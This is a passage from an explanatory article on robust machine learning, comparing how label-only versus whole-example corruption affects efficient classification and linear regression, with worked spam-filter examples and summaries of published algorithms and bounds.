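The figures also assume that the clean rule belongs to the class, and the zero for malicious classification noise depends heavily on this assumption. Suppose the provider must choose between two filters, where filter A is wrong on 9% of the mail and filter B on a different 10%. Random flips would leave A ahead, since they treat both filters alike. But an adversary with access to a random tenth of the labels can flip only those on messages that B gets wrong, which make up 1% of the mail. Filter A then disagrees with 10% of the labels and filter B with 9%, so ERM picks the worse filter, however large the sample. The loss is limited because the adversary can exploit only the mistakes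 that the better filter already makes. At η = 0.1, ERM's extra error is at most a quarter of the error of the best filter in the class, and it disappears when that filter is perfect.

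## Does label-only corruption make efficient classification possible?

The error figures in the previous section assume a learner with unlimited computing time. ERM has to find the best rule in a class, and the number of rules usually grows exponentially with the number of features, d. An efficient algorithm must finish in time polynomial in d. Even when the adversary changes only labels, such an algorithm also needs either milder label errors or some knowledge of how the features are distributed. In the past two years, researchers have shown that a learner with some knowledge of the feature distribution can often cope with false features almost as well as with false labels.

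### Linear filters with some false labels

The standard test case is the *halfspace*, or linear classifier, which adds up a weight for each word in a message and compares the total with a threshold. If every label is correct, each training example gives one linear inequality that the weights must satisfy, and linear programming solves the system quickly. If some labels are false, the inequalities may have no common solution, and the learner must choose which of them to violate.

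*Weighted Polynomial Approximations* (2014) cites a proof that agnostic learning of halfspaces is NP-hard if the learner must itself return a halfspace. Talwar cites results showing that even getting within a constant multiple of the lowest possible error is hard, and that under somewhat stronger assumptions it remains hard for learners that may return any kind of rule.

These results already assume that the adversary leaves the features alone. The features are then drawn from the clean distribution D, but a distribution-free guarantee must hold for every D, including one designed to make the search hard. Under the label-only assumption, the adversary cannot plant messages, but genuine mail may still make the search hard.

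Restricting the label errors further helps somewhat. If every label flips with the same probability, many efficient algorithms for clean data can be adapted to reach any desired accuracy. Under Massart noise, the flip probability varies but stays below η. Talwar cites a result by Ilias Diakonikolas and colleagues that an efficient algorithm can learn halfspaces under this noise with error close to η, for any distribution of features.

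That bound can be far above the error of the best filter. Suppose labels on newsletters, which make up 5% of the mail, flip with probability 30%, and all other labels flip with probability 1%. The clean rule disagrees with only about 2.5% of the labels, and ERM would match it given enough data and time. The efficient algorithm guarantees only an error of about 30%, because its bound depends on the highest flip rate. In 2022 Diakonikolas, Daniel Kane and colleagues gave evidence that this gap is unavoidable. If the problem of learning with errors, on which some modern cryptography relies, is as hard as cryptographers believe, no efficient algorithm can guarantee an error much below η, even when the average flip rate is tiny.

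If the features are known to have a log-concave distribution, a polynomial-time algorithm can come within ε of the best halfspace's error under Massart noise, according to a result cited in *A Fully Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Robustly Learning Halfspaces over the Hypercube* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025). Log-concave distributions, such as the Gaussian, have a single peak and thin tails.

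### Fitting a polynomial to the labels

A known distribution of features also helps against an adversary that chooses which labels to flip. Adam Kalai, Adam Klivans, Yishay Mansour and Rocco Servedio showed this in 2008 with a method called L1 polynomial regression. It has three steps:

1. Choose a degree ℓ and expand each message into all products of up to ℓ of its features. With 100 features and degree 4, this gives about 4.6 million products.
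2. Find the polynomial p of degree ℓ that minimises the average of |p(x) − y| over the training examples. This is a linear program, because p is a weighted sum of the products.
3. Choose the cut-off t that gives the fewest mistakes on the training data, and flag a message as spam if p(x) > t.

The method works if some polynomial p* of degree ℓ approximates the clean rule c* well enough that the mean of |p*(x) − c*(x)| over genuine mail is at most ε. Flipping a label changes |p*(x) − y| by at most 2, so the average absolute error of p* on the corrupted data is at most 2η + ε. The regression finds a polynomial whose error is no larger. If the learner drew its cut-off at random between −1 and 1, it would misclassify each example with probability at most half of that example's absolute error. The best cut-off is no worse than a random one, so the filter's output differs from at most a fraction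 η + ε/2 of the reported labels. A fraction η of those labels may be false, so the filter's true error is at most 2η + ε/2, or about 2η when ε is small. No deterministic hypothesis can guarantee an error below 2η when an adversary chooses which labels to flip.

The proof that p* exists depends on the known distribution. A halfspace jumps from −1 to +1 at its boundary, and no polynomial can approximate such a jump closely everywhere. Under a Gaussian distribution, a polynomial can approximate the halfspace well for most messages, because few lie very close to the boundary and few lie so far out that the polynomial takes extreme values.

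The running time grows roughly as d to the power ℓ, where ℓ is the degree. For halfspaces with features spread uniformly over the *hypercube* (all combinations of d yes-or-no features), the 2008 analysis needed a degree of order 1/ε⁴. *Tight Bounds on ℓ₁ Approximation and Learning of Self-Bounding Functions* (2014) lowered this to log(1/ε)/ε². Even if the constants are 1 and the logarithm is ignored, the degree is 100 at ε = 0.1. The running time is polynomial in d for any fixed ε, but the algorithm is infeasible to run at that degree.

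A much faster method with the same accuracy seems unlikely. Chandrasekaran and colleagues note that an algorithm with an exponent of order 1/ε^(2−β), for any constant β above zero, would also speed up learning parities from noisy labels, another long-standing hard problem. According to *Agnostic learning in (almost) optimal time via Gaussian surface area* (2026), L1 regression is still in practice the only choice for efficient agnostic learning under distributional assumptions. With Gaussian features, it is essentially optimal among *statistical query* algorithms, which use only estimated averages over the data, not individual examples.

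### One planted message far from the rest

The argument for L1 regression fails if the adversary can change features. Suppose a single feature x has a standard Gaussian distribution and the clean rule is the sign of x. The cubic polynomial with the smallest mean squared error is about 1.2x − 0.133x³. With a tenth of the labels flipped, its average absolute error is at most about 0.7. If the adversary then replaces one example in 10,000 with one at x = 100, where the cubic's value is about −133,000, the average absolute error rises by about 13.

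The regression finds a polynomial with an error no larger than the cubic's, but the cubic's error is now so large that we can't conclude anything about the filter from this. Moving the planted message further out makes the cubic's error even larger. An adversary that can only flip labels can't do this, because genuine messages with x = 100 almost never occur.

Deleting every message that looks extreme may not remove the planted ones. In high dimensions, a planted message can be ordinary in each feature and still give some polynomial an enormous value. The learner does not know p*, so it does not know which polynomial to protect. In *The Power of Iterative Filtering for Supervised Learning with (Heavy) Contamination*, Klivans, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025) solved this problem for nasty noise, which they call *bounded contamination*. Their method, iterative polynomial filtering, cleans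 the features before the regression starts.

The filter needs a trusted unlabelled sample for comparison. It considers every polynomial of a given degree whose average size on the trusted sample is small, and it proceeds as follows:

1. Remove any training message at which one of these polynomials exceeds a fixed, very high limit.
2. Among the same polynomials, find the one with the largest average on the remaining training data. If that average is small, stop.
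3. Otherwise, find a level that this polynomial exceeds at least about twice as often in the training data as in the trusted sample. Remove all the training messages above that level and return to step 2.

Suppose the polynomial found in step 2 exceeds some level on 1% of the trusted messages but on 5% of 10,000 training messages. The filter removes those 500 messages, of which only about 100 can be genuine. In the least favourable case, the polynomial exceeds the level only twice as often in the training data as in the trusted sample, so the filter removes about one genuine message for each planted one. A level with at least this ratio always exists when the polynomial's average on the training data is too large. If the polynomial exceeded every level less than twice as often in the training data as in the trusted sample, that average would be small too.

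The filter limits the size of p* on the training data even though p* is unknown. Since p* is close to a rule whose values are −1 and +1, its square is close to 1 on average, so the polynomial p*² − 1 is small on genuine mail and is therefore one of those the filter checks. After filtering, p*² also averages close to 1 on the training data, so any planted messages that survive cannot make p* large enough to spoil the regression.

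The genuine features must have a *hypercontractive* distribution, which means that a polynomial with a small average size rarely takes huge values. Formally, there must be a constant A such that every polynomial p of any degree ℓ satisfies

E[|p(x)|^t] ≤ (At)^(ℓt) · (E[|p(x)|])^t, for every t ≥ 2,

and each single feature must have a finite average size. Gaussian distributions, all log-concave distributions and independent yes-or-no features meet this condition. Without it, genuine messages could produce the same extreme values as planted ones, and the filter could not separate them.

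The resulting error is at most 2η + ε, the same as for L1 regression with false labels. Each planted message can cause the learner to make two mistakes. One is on the genuine message it replaced. The other comes either from the planted message itself, if it passes the filter, or from the loss of a genuine message that the filter removes along with it. Klivans and colleagues add that if no rule in the class fits the clean labels perfectly, the bound rises only by the error of the best rule.

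### Running times for three kinds of corruption

The 2025 result also covers richer classes than halfspaces. An intersection of k halfspaces flags a message only if the message passes all k linear tests. If a monotone rule on yes-or-no features flags a message, it still flags that message when more features are present. The table shows how the running time grows with the excess error fixed at 0.1, omitting constants and logarithmic factors in the exponents.

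| Class and features | False labels only | Bounded contamination | Heavy contamination, half the data planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections of k halfspaces, Gaussian features | d^(log k) | d^(log k) | d^(k⁶) |
| Monotone rules, uniform on the hypercube | 2^(√d) | 2^(√d) | At least 2^d |

For a fixed excess error, false features don't change the growth rates in the first two columns. The best earlier method for intersections under bounded contamination guaranteed only 4η, and its exponent grew as k⁶. For eight halfspaces, log₂ k is 3 and k⁶ is 262,144. No nontrivial algorithm previously existed for monotone rules under bounded contamination.

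However, the 2025 method is more sensitive to the excess error ε. For intersections of halfspaces, its exponent contains 1/ε⁸, while the exponent in the comparable bound for false labels contains 1/ε⁴. At ε = 0.1, these factors are 100 million and 10,000.

Under *heavy contamination*, the adversary can't remove genuine examples but can add others, up to a stated ratio. The error bound depends on how well the best rule in the class fits all the data, including the planted examples, so the guarantee doesn't conflict with the limit of one half on the corruption rate. Suppose there are 10,000 genuine and 10,000 planted messages, and the best rule contradicts 300 of the 20,000 labels. The guarantee then limits the learner's error to 300/10,000, or 3%, plus ε. If the planted labels contradict the genuine ones so often that every rule makes thousands of mistakes, the bound becomes useless.

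The algorithm needs *sandwiching* polynomials, one that is never below the clean rule and one that is never above it, with a small average gap between them. These bounds hold at every point, including any the adversary plants, whereas an ordinary approximation only has to be good on average over genuine mail. So if the filter keeps the average gap small on the training data, both polynomials must be close to the rule there.

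Monotone rules show why an ordinary approximation isn't strong enough. Suppose the clean rule marks all messages as spam or all as legitimate, and the adversary adds an equal number of random messages with the opposite label. With 100 yes-or-no features, the chance that one random message has every feature of another is (3/4)^100, or about 3 in 10 trillion. Among 20,000 messages there is almost certainly no such pair, so some monotone rule fits all the labels, genuine and false. Under the bound, the learner's error must then be at most ε, but the learner can only guess which half of the data is genuine. Klivans and colleagues conclude that learning monotone rules under heavy contamination requires exponentially many examples in d.

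### Halving the error

Blanc's randomised learner lowers the error under nasty noise from 2η to η if it has a trusted unlabelled sample, but it takes too long to run. *Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives an efficient algorithm that reaches the same error under certain conditions. Before this paper, there was no efficient algorithm with error η + ε even for a single halfspace with Gaussian features.

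Their first algorithm assumes that the learner can call an ERM subroutine. Like Blanc's method, it compares a filter's distance from each rule with the corruption estimated for that rule, but it works in rounds instead of searching all possible filters. In each round, it uses the majority vote of a weighted mixture of rules as the filter. It then looks for the rule whose distance from the filters so far most exceeds its estimated corruption, and shifts the mixture slightly towards that rule. Finding this rule is itself an ERM problem, on data with artificial labels and weights. For each new message, the final hypothesis applies the filter from a randomly chosen round.

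In every round, the excess distance averaged over the mixture is at most about ε. A theorem from online optimisation guarantees that, over many rounds, no single rule has an average excess much larger than that of the mixtures. This includes the clean rule, which the learner never identifies. The clean rule's estimated corruption is at most about η, so the final error is at most η + ε.

As written, the algorithm takes (300/ε)⁴ rounds, or 81 trillion at ε = 0.1. It also relies on ERM, which is NP-hard for halfspaces in the worst case. The second algorithm in the paper avoids ERM by replacing the mixture of rules with a polynomial, which it adjusts slightly in each round. It works for hypercontractive features if low-degree polynomials approximate the class in mean square. A single pass of the 2025 filter does not control the averages precisely enough for an error of η, so the algorithm filters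 the data again with different weights in every round.

Both algorithms need a trusted unlabelled sample. Blanc's lower bound of 1.5η for unknown distributions shows that no algorithm could reach η in general without such a sample or equivalent knowledge of the distribution. The polynomial method needs a very large sample. With 100 features, degree-1 polynomials and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 100 billion messages, even with its constants and logarithms set to 1.

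For several classes, the new running times nearly match those for false labels. The exponent for intersections of k halfspaces is now of order log(k)/ε², which removes most of the slowdown from the 2025 method. The gap is larger for classes known only to have good polynomial approximations in average absolute error, the condition that L1 regression needs. For these classes, the new algorithm requires polynomials of degree ℓ²/ε⁴, while L1 regression needs degree ℓ. If ℓ = 4 and ε = 0.1, the new algorithm needs degree 160,000, again ignoring constants.

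This slower result covers only two feature distributions, the Gaussian and the uniform distribution on the hypercube. The hypercube case depends on a theorem from a collection of mathematical papers that OpenAI released in 2026, and Klivans and colleagues say they have not verified the theorem. If it is correct, then under either distribution, any reasonable class that a statistical query algorithm can learn efficiently from false labels can also be learned efficiently from false examples.

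### Accepting a larger error

A learner can avoid exponents that grow with 1/ε by giving up some accuracy. For halfspaces with Gaussian features, some algorithms run in time polynomial in d and 1/ε and reach an error within a constant factor of the best possible. They rely on anti-concentration, which means that little of the data lies close to any boundary. Yes-or-no features lack this property. For example, if two features are each −1 or +1 at random, their sum is zero for half of all messages, so half the data lies on the boundary where the sum changes sign.

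Chandrasekaran and colleagues found the first algorithm for halfspaces on the hypercube that runs in polynomial time in both d and 1/ε, although its error is not within a constant factor of the best. It identifies the few features that influence the label most. If the remaining features have weights of similar size, their weighted sum is almost Gaussian, and the algorithm can use tools for continuous data. Otherwise, the few influential features are enough on their own. The algorithm tolerates corruption of whole examples, although nobody had previously achieved the same result even when only labels were corrupted.

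Its error bound, of order η^(1/25), is weak. If the hidden constant is 1, the bound is about 0.91 at η = 0.1, which is worse than random guessing, and an error of 0.1 would require a corruption rate of 10⁻²⁵. Chandrasekaran and colleagues think the exponent could be improved. Their result shows that a polynomial running time is possible in principle, but it does not yet give a useful guarantee at realistic corruption rates.

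### Random and chosen positions for efficient learners

The adversary's choice of which examples to corrupt also affects what efficient algorithms can do. In distribution-free learning, the conversion by Blanc and colleagues from malicious to nasty noise keeps the learner efficient and adds up to about η to the error. Any class that is efficiently learnable under malicious noise in this setting is therefore also efficiently learnable under nasty noise at the same rate.

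A nasty adversary changes the distribution of genuine mail by deleting messages, and the messages it adds resemble malicious noise on the new distribution. A distribution-free learner can handle the new distribution just as well as the original.

The adversary may also have read the whole sample before deciding what to delete. Blanc and Gregory Valiant's conversion between oblivious and adaptive adversaries removes this advantage. The learner collects a polynomially larger sample and runs the original algorithm on a random part of it. The adversary does not know which part the learner will use, so it cannot tailor its corruption to that part.

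The equivalence fails when the learner relies on a known distribution, because the deletions change that distribution. Blanc and colleagues proved that the ratio between the malicious and nasty noise rates that efficient algorithms can tolerate can then be arbitrarily large, if one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, and most of cryptography depends on them. For example, when the features are uniform on the hypercube, there is a class that an efficient algorithm can learn to high accuracy with malicious noise at some rate η, but that no efficient algorithm can learn to even 51% accuracy with nasty noise at rate η/1,000.

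The algorithm that succeeds under malicious noise exploits contradictory labels. If the same message is labeled spam in one example and legitimate in another, the adversary must have planted at least one of them, which gives the algorithm some information about where the adversary has been active. An adversary that can choose which examples to replace can remove the genuine copy and leave no contradiction.

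Many learning algorithms don't use such clues. Blanc and colleagues say that an algorithm *ignores contradictory examples* if adding the same message twice, once with each label, never changes its output. ERM has this property because the pair adds one mistake to every rule. For efficient algorithms of this kind, the tolerable rates under the two noise models differ by at most a factor of two. An algorithm that tolerates 10% malicious noise yields an efficient learner for any rate of nasty noise below 5%. Roughly, a malicious adversary needs two planted examples to imitate one replacement, one to cancel the genuine example and one to add the false one. The factor of two cannot be improved if one-way functions exist.

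The classes with the large gap were built from cryptographic functions for the proof. Halfspaces and other classes that low-degree polynomials approximate well do not have this gap, because Klivans and colleagues' algorithms already handle nasty noise for them.

### What intact features still save

When the distribution is known and hypercontractive, these classes can be learned efficiently with or without the label-only assumption. The assumption still reduces the resources needed. Its most practical benefit is that L1 regression needs no separate trusted sample, whereas the filtering algorithms need a very large one.

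A learner also needs to know less about the distribution when only labels are corrupted. Several problems with label noise have algorithms that work across a broad family of distributions. The filtering algorithms instead need samples from the particular distribution of genuine features, and Klivans and colleagues list removing this requirement as an open problem.

Intact features matter most for the simple methods that people use in practice, such as minimising the hinge loss. Talwar's guarantee for this method requires a margin and requires each class's messages to come from a few well-spread, log-concave groups. With 10,000 features and a margin on the order of 0.01, it tolerates a constant fraction of false labels, but arbitrary false examples only up to a fraction on the order of 1%.

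The margin and the assumption about how the data are spread are both important. Talwar cites a result showing that, without a margin, even a small error rate can make any method that minimises a convex loss fail badly. With a margin γ but no assumption about spread, such methods can tolerate malicious noise only up to a rate of order εγ, where ε is the target error. If ε is 1% and γ is 0.01, that is about one example in 10,000.

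The assumption about the distribution also limits where the guarantees apply. Word counts in real mail are not Gaussian, and features probably do not occur independently, since "free" and "offer" often appear together. If the provider's trusted sample is out of date, the filter may treat a new kind of genuine message as planted and delete it, along with its correct labels. Even when every feature is genuine, a few unusual messages can affect L1 regression as much as planted ones. When the assumption fails, the proven error bound no longer applies, and neither algorithm gives a warning unless the learner adds a test of the assumption.

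## Why does the assumption matter more in linear regression?

In linear regression the label is a number, such as the seconds a recipient spends reading a message, and the learner predicts it as a weighted sum of the features. With a single feature x, the model is y = βx plus noise, and the learner estimates β. A misclassified message always counts as one mistake, but a predicted number can be wrong by any amount. An adversary that controls features can exploit this with very few examples.

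### One planted point against 99 honest ones

Suppose there are 100 noiseless training points, each with x equal to 1 or −1, and the true β is 1. The learner uses least absolute deviations, which picks the β that minimises the sum of |y − βx|. Each term equals |x| · |y/x − β|, so the best β is a median of the ratios y/x, weighted by |x|.

Here every weight is 1. If an adversary changes 49 labels to any values, 51 points still have the ratio 1, so the median is 1 and the fit is exactly right.

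If the adversary may instead replace one whole point, it can insert a point with x = 1,000 and y = 0. This point has ratio 0 and weight 1,000, while the other 99 points have a combined weight of 99. The weighted median is therefore 0, and the learner predicts 0 for every input even though 99% of its data are correct.

The planted point has high *leverage*, meaning that its features let it pull the fit towards itself. In ordinary least squares, a point's leverage is how far the prediction at that point moves when its label rises by one. With one feature, this is x² divided by the sum of all the squared x values. Each original point had leverage 0.01 before the planted point was added. The planted point has leverage 0.9999, so the fitted line passes almost exactly through it.

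The planted point doesn't look suspicious after the fit. Least squares gives β of about 0.0001, and its predictions miss the planted label by 0.1 and each honest label by about 1, so a learner that discarded the worst-fitting point would discard an honest one.

An adversary that changes only labels is limited to the leverage that genuine examples already have. How much this protects the learner depends on how the genuine features are spread, which examples the adversary can relabel, and whether it sees their features. Below, *prediction error* means the root mean square difference, over genuine examples, between the learned and true weighted sums, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise in uncorrupted labels.

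### Discarding the labels that fit worst

When all the features are genuine, a learner can look for false labels among the points that fit badly. Finding the best set of points to keep is NP-hard in general, but a simple procedure called hard thresholding often works. Bhatia, Jain and Kar (2015), in *Robust Regression via Hard Thresholding*, trace the idea to Legendre, who in 1805 recommended rejecting the equations with the largest errors and solving the others. The procedure has four steps:

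1. Fit ordinary least squares to all the points.
2. Compute how far the fit misses each label.
3. Set aside a fixed fraction of the points, at least η, with the largest misses.
4. Refit to the remaining points and return to step 2, where the points set aside get another chance.

Suppose 10 of the 100 labels are false and each gives the ratio y/x = 21. The first fit is the average ratio, which is 3. It is off by 2 on the correct labels and by 18 on the false ones, so the learner sets aside those 10, and the next fit is exactly 1.

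Bhatia and colleagues prove that this procedure recovers the true coefficients exactly if the uncorrupted labels contain no noise, even when an adversary reads all the data before choosing which labels to change. Let Λ be the most that any fraction η of the points can contribute to the sum of squared features in any direction, and let λ be the least that any fraction 1 − η can contribute. The proof requires (1 + √2)Λ < λ, which limits the points' leverage. When every x is 1 or −1, all points contribute equally, and the condition allows up to 29 false labels in 100.

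The procedure can fail when 40 labels are false. Suppose 31 of them give the ratio 11 and nine give the ratio 101. The first fit is 13.1, which is closer to 11 than to 1, so the learner sets aside the nine extreme points and 31 honest ones. The next fit is about 6.2, still slightly closer to 11 than to 1, so the learner keeps the same mixture and the fit stops changing. Least absolute deviations would have returned 1, because 60 of the 100 ratios equal 1.

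For Gaussian features, the guarantee covers only corruption rates below 1/65, or about 1.5%, because the adversary can target the points that are extreme in some direction. The number of examples needed is proportional to the number of features d. In experiments by Bhatia and colleagues, the method tolerated much more corruption than the proof allows. On a problem with 50,000 features and about 40% false labels, one variant was more than 20 times faster than the best solver for least absolute deviations.

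Noise in the honest labels rules out exact recovery, because it can hide an adversary's small changes. Suppose again that x is 1 or −1 and that the honest labels have Gaussian noise. With η = 0.05, an adversary that sees the features can make two values of β that are 0.13σ apart produce identical data, so any learner is wrong by at least 0.066σ for one of them. *Adaptive Hard Thresholding for Near-optimal Consistent Robust Regression* (Suggala, Bhatia and colleagues, 2019) states the limit more generally: no learner can guarantee an error below the order of ησ against an adaptive adversary, however much data it has.

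### False labels that do not depend on the features

This limit disappears if the adversary is oblivious. In research on regression, "oblivious" usually means that the amount added to a label cannot depend on that example's features. This is stricter than requiring the adversary to fix a strategy in advance, because such a strategy could still treat some kinds of example differently. The closest model in classification is random label flipping, where the error also approaches zero as the amount of data grows.

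Most of the labels may then be false. Suppose there are 1,000 points with x equal to 1 or −1 at random and true β equal to 1, and an adversary that cannot see x increases 800 of the labels by 50. By chance, 420 of these 800 points might have x = 1 and 380 have x = −1. Under least absolute deviations, the 420 pull the estimate of β upwards and the 380 pull it downwards, each with strength 1, for a net upward pull of 40. The 200 uncorrupted points hold the estimate at 1 with a combined strength of 200, so the fit is exact. If the adversary could see x, it would add 50 where x = 1 and subtract 50 where x = −1. All 800 corrupted points would then pull the estimate upwards, and the learner would return β = 51.

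Gao and Lafferty (2020) prove a general version of this in *Model Repair*. With suitable random features and no noise in the honest labels, least absolute deviations recovers the coefficients exactly if d/n is below a constant times (1 − η)², where n is the number of examples. They say the method can tolerate corruption rates near one because the features are uncorrupted. If an adversary can corrupt whole examples, exact recovery is possible only when the corruption rate is below some small constant. In their application, the "labels" are the stored parameters of a trained model, some of which have been damaged, and the features come from the original training data.

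If the honest labels are noisy, the learner can use the *Huber loss*, which squares small misses but grows only in proportion to large ones. (Peter Huber also gave his name to the contamination model in the earlier table, which is a separate idea.) d'Orsi, Novikov and Steurer (2020), in *Consistent regression when oblivious outliers overwhelm*, show that with independent standard Gaussian features its squared error is at most of order

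d / ((1 − η)² n),

where 1 − η is the fraction of labels whose noise is at most 1. This is the best possible rate up to constants. With 100 features, a million examples and 90% of the labels false, the error is about 0.1, leaving out the constant. With every label honest it would be about 0.01. The learner needs 100 times as many examples to make up for the false labels, but it can make the error as small as it likes.

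d'Orsi and colleagues also give a faster algorithm that resembles the opening example. For each feature, it takes the median of the labels divided by that feature. It then subtracts the resulting predictions from the labels and repeats the process on fresh examples.

For features that aren't Gaussian, d'Orsi and colleagues assume that the corruption is symmetric around zero and that the features are *well-spread*, meaning that no weighted sum of the features gets nearly all its size from a few examples. Suppose a feature is nonzero in only five of a million examples. If 90% of the labels are false, there is a 59% chance that all five relevant labels are false, and the other examples contain no information about that feature's coefficient. Some condition of this kind is therefore unavoidable. It limits the leverage of the original data, since the adversary cannot add any leverage.

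A feature that never varies causes a different problem. *Robust Linear Regression for General Feature Distribution* (Norman, Weinberger and Levy, 2022) considers the case where x = 1 for every example and β is either 1 or −1. An adversary that reverses half the labels at random produces an even mixture of 1 and −1 for both values of β, so no learner can tell which is correct. In the example with 800 false labels, a learner that also fits a constant term would set it to 50 instead of 0 but still find the right slope. Norman and colleagues prove that if the features vary in every direction, the squared error shrinks at a rate of order 1/((1 − η)² n), without assuming that the corruption is symmetric or that the features are Gaussian.

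Hard thresholding must be modified to handle this much corruption. Suggala and colleagues show that a fixed threshold can leave the procedure stuck at a bad fit, so they adapt the threshold in each round and add randomness. Their method tolerates a corruption rate of 1 − c/log log n, where n is the number of examples and c is a constant. This rate approaches one slowly as n grows, and with a million examples and c = 1 it is 62%. They mention click fraud and fake ratings as applications. They also use the method for honest measurements with occasional large errors, treating each such error as an oblivious corruption. The method works even for Cauchy noise, which has no finite mean or variance.

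### No assumption about how the features are spread

An adversary that sees the features does far less damage if chance decides which labels it can change. Chen, Koehler and colleagues (2020), in *Online and Distribution-Free Robustness*, study labels that are open to tampering with probability η each, while the features may be any vectors of length at most 1. Let R be a limit on the size of the true predictions. For any η below one half, their algorithm reaches a prediction error of order

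ησ√(log(1/η))

plus terms that vanish as n grows. At η = 0.05, the first part is about 0.09σ, which is close to the limit of order ησ.

Chen and colleagues also show why both restrictions on the adversary are needed. Suppose a feature x is 1 for the 500 of 10,000 messages that have a rare type of attachment, and 0 for the rest. The true coefficient is either 100 or −100, the noise has σ = 1, and η is 0.05.

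The attacks resemble those on message v in classification. An adversary that chooses which labels to change replaces all 500 informative ones. One that replaces whole examples at random positions inserts about 475 messages with x = 1 and labels of the opposite sign, which balance the 475 honest ones. In either case, the learner's best guess for the coefficient is zero, and its prediction error is 100 × √0.05, or about 22. If the adversary can change only labels at random positions, the honest labels outnumber the corrupted ones 475 to 25.

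In classification, the damage on a group that makes up 5% of the mail is at most 5 percentage points. In regression it also grows with the range of the predictions:

| Prediction error for arbitrary features | Random positions | Chosen positions |
|---|---|---|
| **Only labels change** | Order ησ√(log(1/η)) | At least order R√η |
| **Whole examples change** | At least order R√η | At least order R√η |

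Hard thresholding is not enough for the top left cell. A learner that can discard 5% of the data could drop all 500 messages with the attachment, and then any coefficient for the attachment would fit the rest perfectly. Chen and colleagues instead alternate between a weighted least-squares fit and an optimisation step that gives less weight to examples that fit badly. A constraint on the weights stops the learner from discarding most of the evidence about any one direction.

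For some feature distributions, every method that minimises a convex loss, including Huber regression and least absolute deviations, has a squared error of at least order η³Rσ. With η = 0.05 and R = 100σ, this is 0.0125σ², five times the ideal order of η²σ², and the ratio grows in proportion to R.

The range R still affects how much data Chen and colleagues' method needs, because the error terms that vanish as data grows contain R and shrink slowly. With 10,000 features, R = 100σ and four million examples, these terms total about 2.6σ, ignoring constants, far more than the 0.09σ that eventually remains. However, a version of the method works when examples arrive one at a time and an adversary picks each new x in response to earlier predictions, and its average squared error has the same limit, up to constants.

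### How spread out the features must be

The bottom row of the table shows that a guarantee against false features needs an assumption about the genuine ones. Research on regression usually assumes nasty noise, which is called *strong contamination* in that field.

Limiting the variance of the features is not enough to limit the prediction error. Suppose x is √20 for 5% of examples and 0 for the rest. The mean of x² is 1, but all of it comes from that 5%. An adversary with η = 0.05 can replace those examples, and the remaining data contain no information about β. Since β could be arbitrarily large, so could the prediction error.

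A guarantee therefore has to assume that no small fraction of the examples accounts for most of the variation in any direction. A common form of this assumption limits the ratio of the fourth moment, the mean of x⁴, to the square of the mean of x². The ratio is 20 in this example and 3 for a Gaussian feature with mean zero. The most extreme 5% of a Gaussian sample accounts for only about 28% of the total of x², so most of the evidence about β remains even if the adversary removes exactly those examples.

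### Filtering and robust gradients

In *Efficient Algorithms and Lower Bounds for Robust Linear Regression*, Diakonikolas, Kong and Stewart (2018) reduce regression to estimating an average when some of the data are false. Suppose first that the features are Gaussian and uncorrelated, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The learner multiplies each example's features x by its label y, and on clean data the resulting vectors yx average to β. It then filters these vectors, much as the method for classifiers filtered messages, but here it checks their variance. If the variance in some direction is well above what clean data would produce, the learner removes the examples that lie too far out in that direction and checks again. When no direction has such excess variance, it takes the average of the remaining vectors as its estimate of β.

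An adversary cannot shift the average much without also raising the variance, which the learner can detect. To shift the average by 1 with 5% of the data, the adversary must place its vectors about 20 units away on average, which adds about 0.05 × 20² = 20 to the variance.

One pass of the filter gives an error of order η log(1/η) times √(σ² + ‖β‖²), where ‖β‖ is the length of the coefficient vector. This error is large when the coefficients are large, because the labels then vary widely even without noise. To reduce it, the learner can subtract its current predictions from the labels and run the filter again on the residuals. Ignoring constants, with η = 0.05, σ = 1 and ‖β‖ = 100, the error falls to about 15 after one round, then to 2.2, 0.37 and 0.16. It settles at about 0.15, which equals ση log(1/η) and does not depend on the size of β.

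If every round reuses the same examples, a single clean example can make the variance look abnormal for an unlucky estimate of β, because clean feature vectors are long (about 100 with 10,000 features). Diakonikolas and colleagues therefore ignore examples with large residuals (the gaps between labels and predictions) within a round and restore them afterwards. This keeps the number of examples needed at about d/η² rather than on the order of d².

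Robust gradient descent improves the coefficients in small steps. *High Dimensional Robust Sparse Regression* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2018) uses it for problems where only a few features matter. The learner starts from β = 0 and computes the gradient x(βx − y) for each example, where βx now stands for the whole weighted sum. The gradient is the direction in which changing the coefficients would increase that example's error fastest. The learner estimates the average gradient with a method that tolerates false data, such as a filter, and moves the coefficients a small step in the opposite direction. After each step, Liu and colleagues keep only the largest coefficients and set the others to zero.

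A single planted point would make an ordinary average of the gradients fail, because each gradient contains x as a factor. The Huber loss does not prevent this, since it limits the effect of the residual but not of x. Liu and colleagues remark that earlier algorithms for false labels, and their proofs, do not seem to extend to false features.

### What the known algorithms need

The filter above relies on knowing the features' *covariance matrix*, which describes how they vary together. If the learner doesn't know this matrix, much depends on the *condition number* κ, the ratio of the features' largest variance to their smallest over all directions. If the largest variance is 1 and the smallest is 0.1, κ is 10.

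A large κ makes gradient estimates unreliable. Suppose the current coefficients are wrong by 1 in the direction with variance 0.1. The true average gradient is then only 0.1, but with η = 0.05 the robust estimate can be off by about √0.05, or 0.22, so it may point the wrong way. In general the relative error is about κ√η, so the method works only if η is below roughly 1/κ².

*On efficient robust regression with subquadratic samples* (Adil, Błasiok and colleagues, 2026) compares the known algorithms for Gaussian features under strong contamination and improves one of them. The table gives their rates and the known optimum for a learner with unlimited time. The last column evaluates these at η = 0.05, κ = 10 and d = 10,000, and omits constants throughout and logarithms in the sample sizes.

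| Method | Examples | Prediction error | Condition | Worked case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited computing time | d/η² | ση | None on κ | 4 million, 0.05σ |
| Filtering, covariance known | d/η² | ση log(1/η) | Features rescaled to equal variance | 4 million, 0.15σ |
| Filtering, covariance estimated first | d²/η² | ση log(1/η) | None on κ | 40 billion, 0.15σ |
| Robust gradient descent (2020 and 2021) | d/η | σκ√η | ηκ² below a constant | No guarantee likely, since ηκ² = 5 |
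| Refitting and filtering in turn, 2021 analysis | d²/η³ + d/η⁴ | σ√(ηκ) | ηκ below a constant | About 800 billion, 0.71σ |
| The same algorithm, 2026 analysis | d/η⁴ | σ√(ηκ) | ηκ below a constant | 1.6 billion, 0.71σ |

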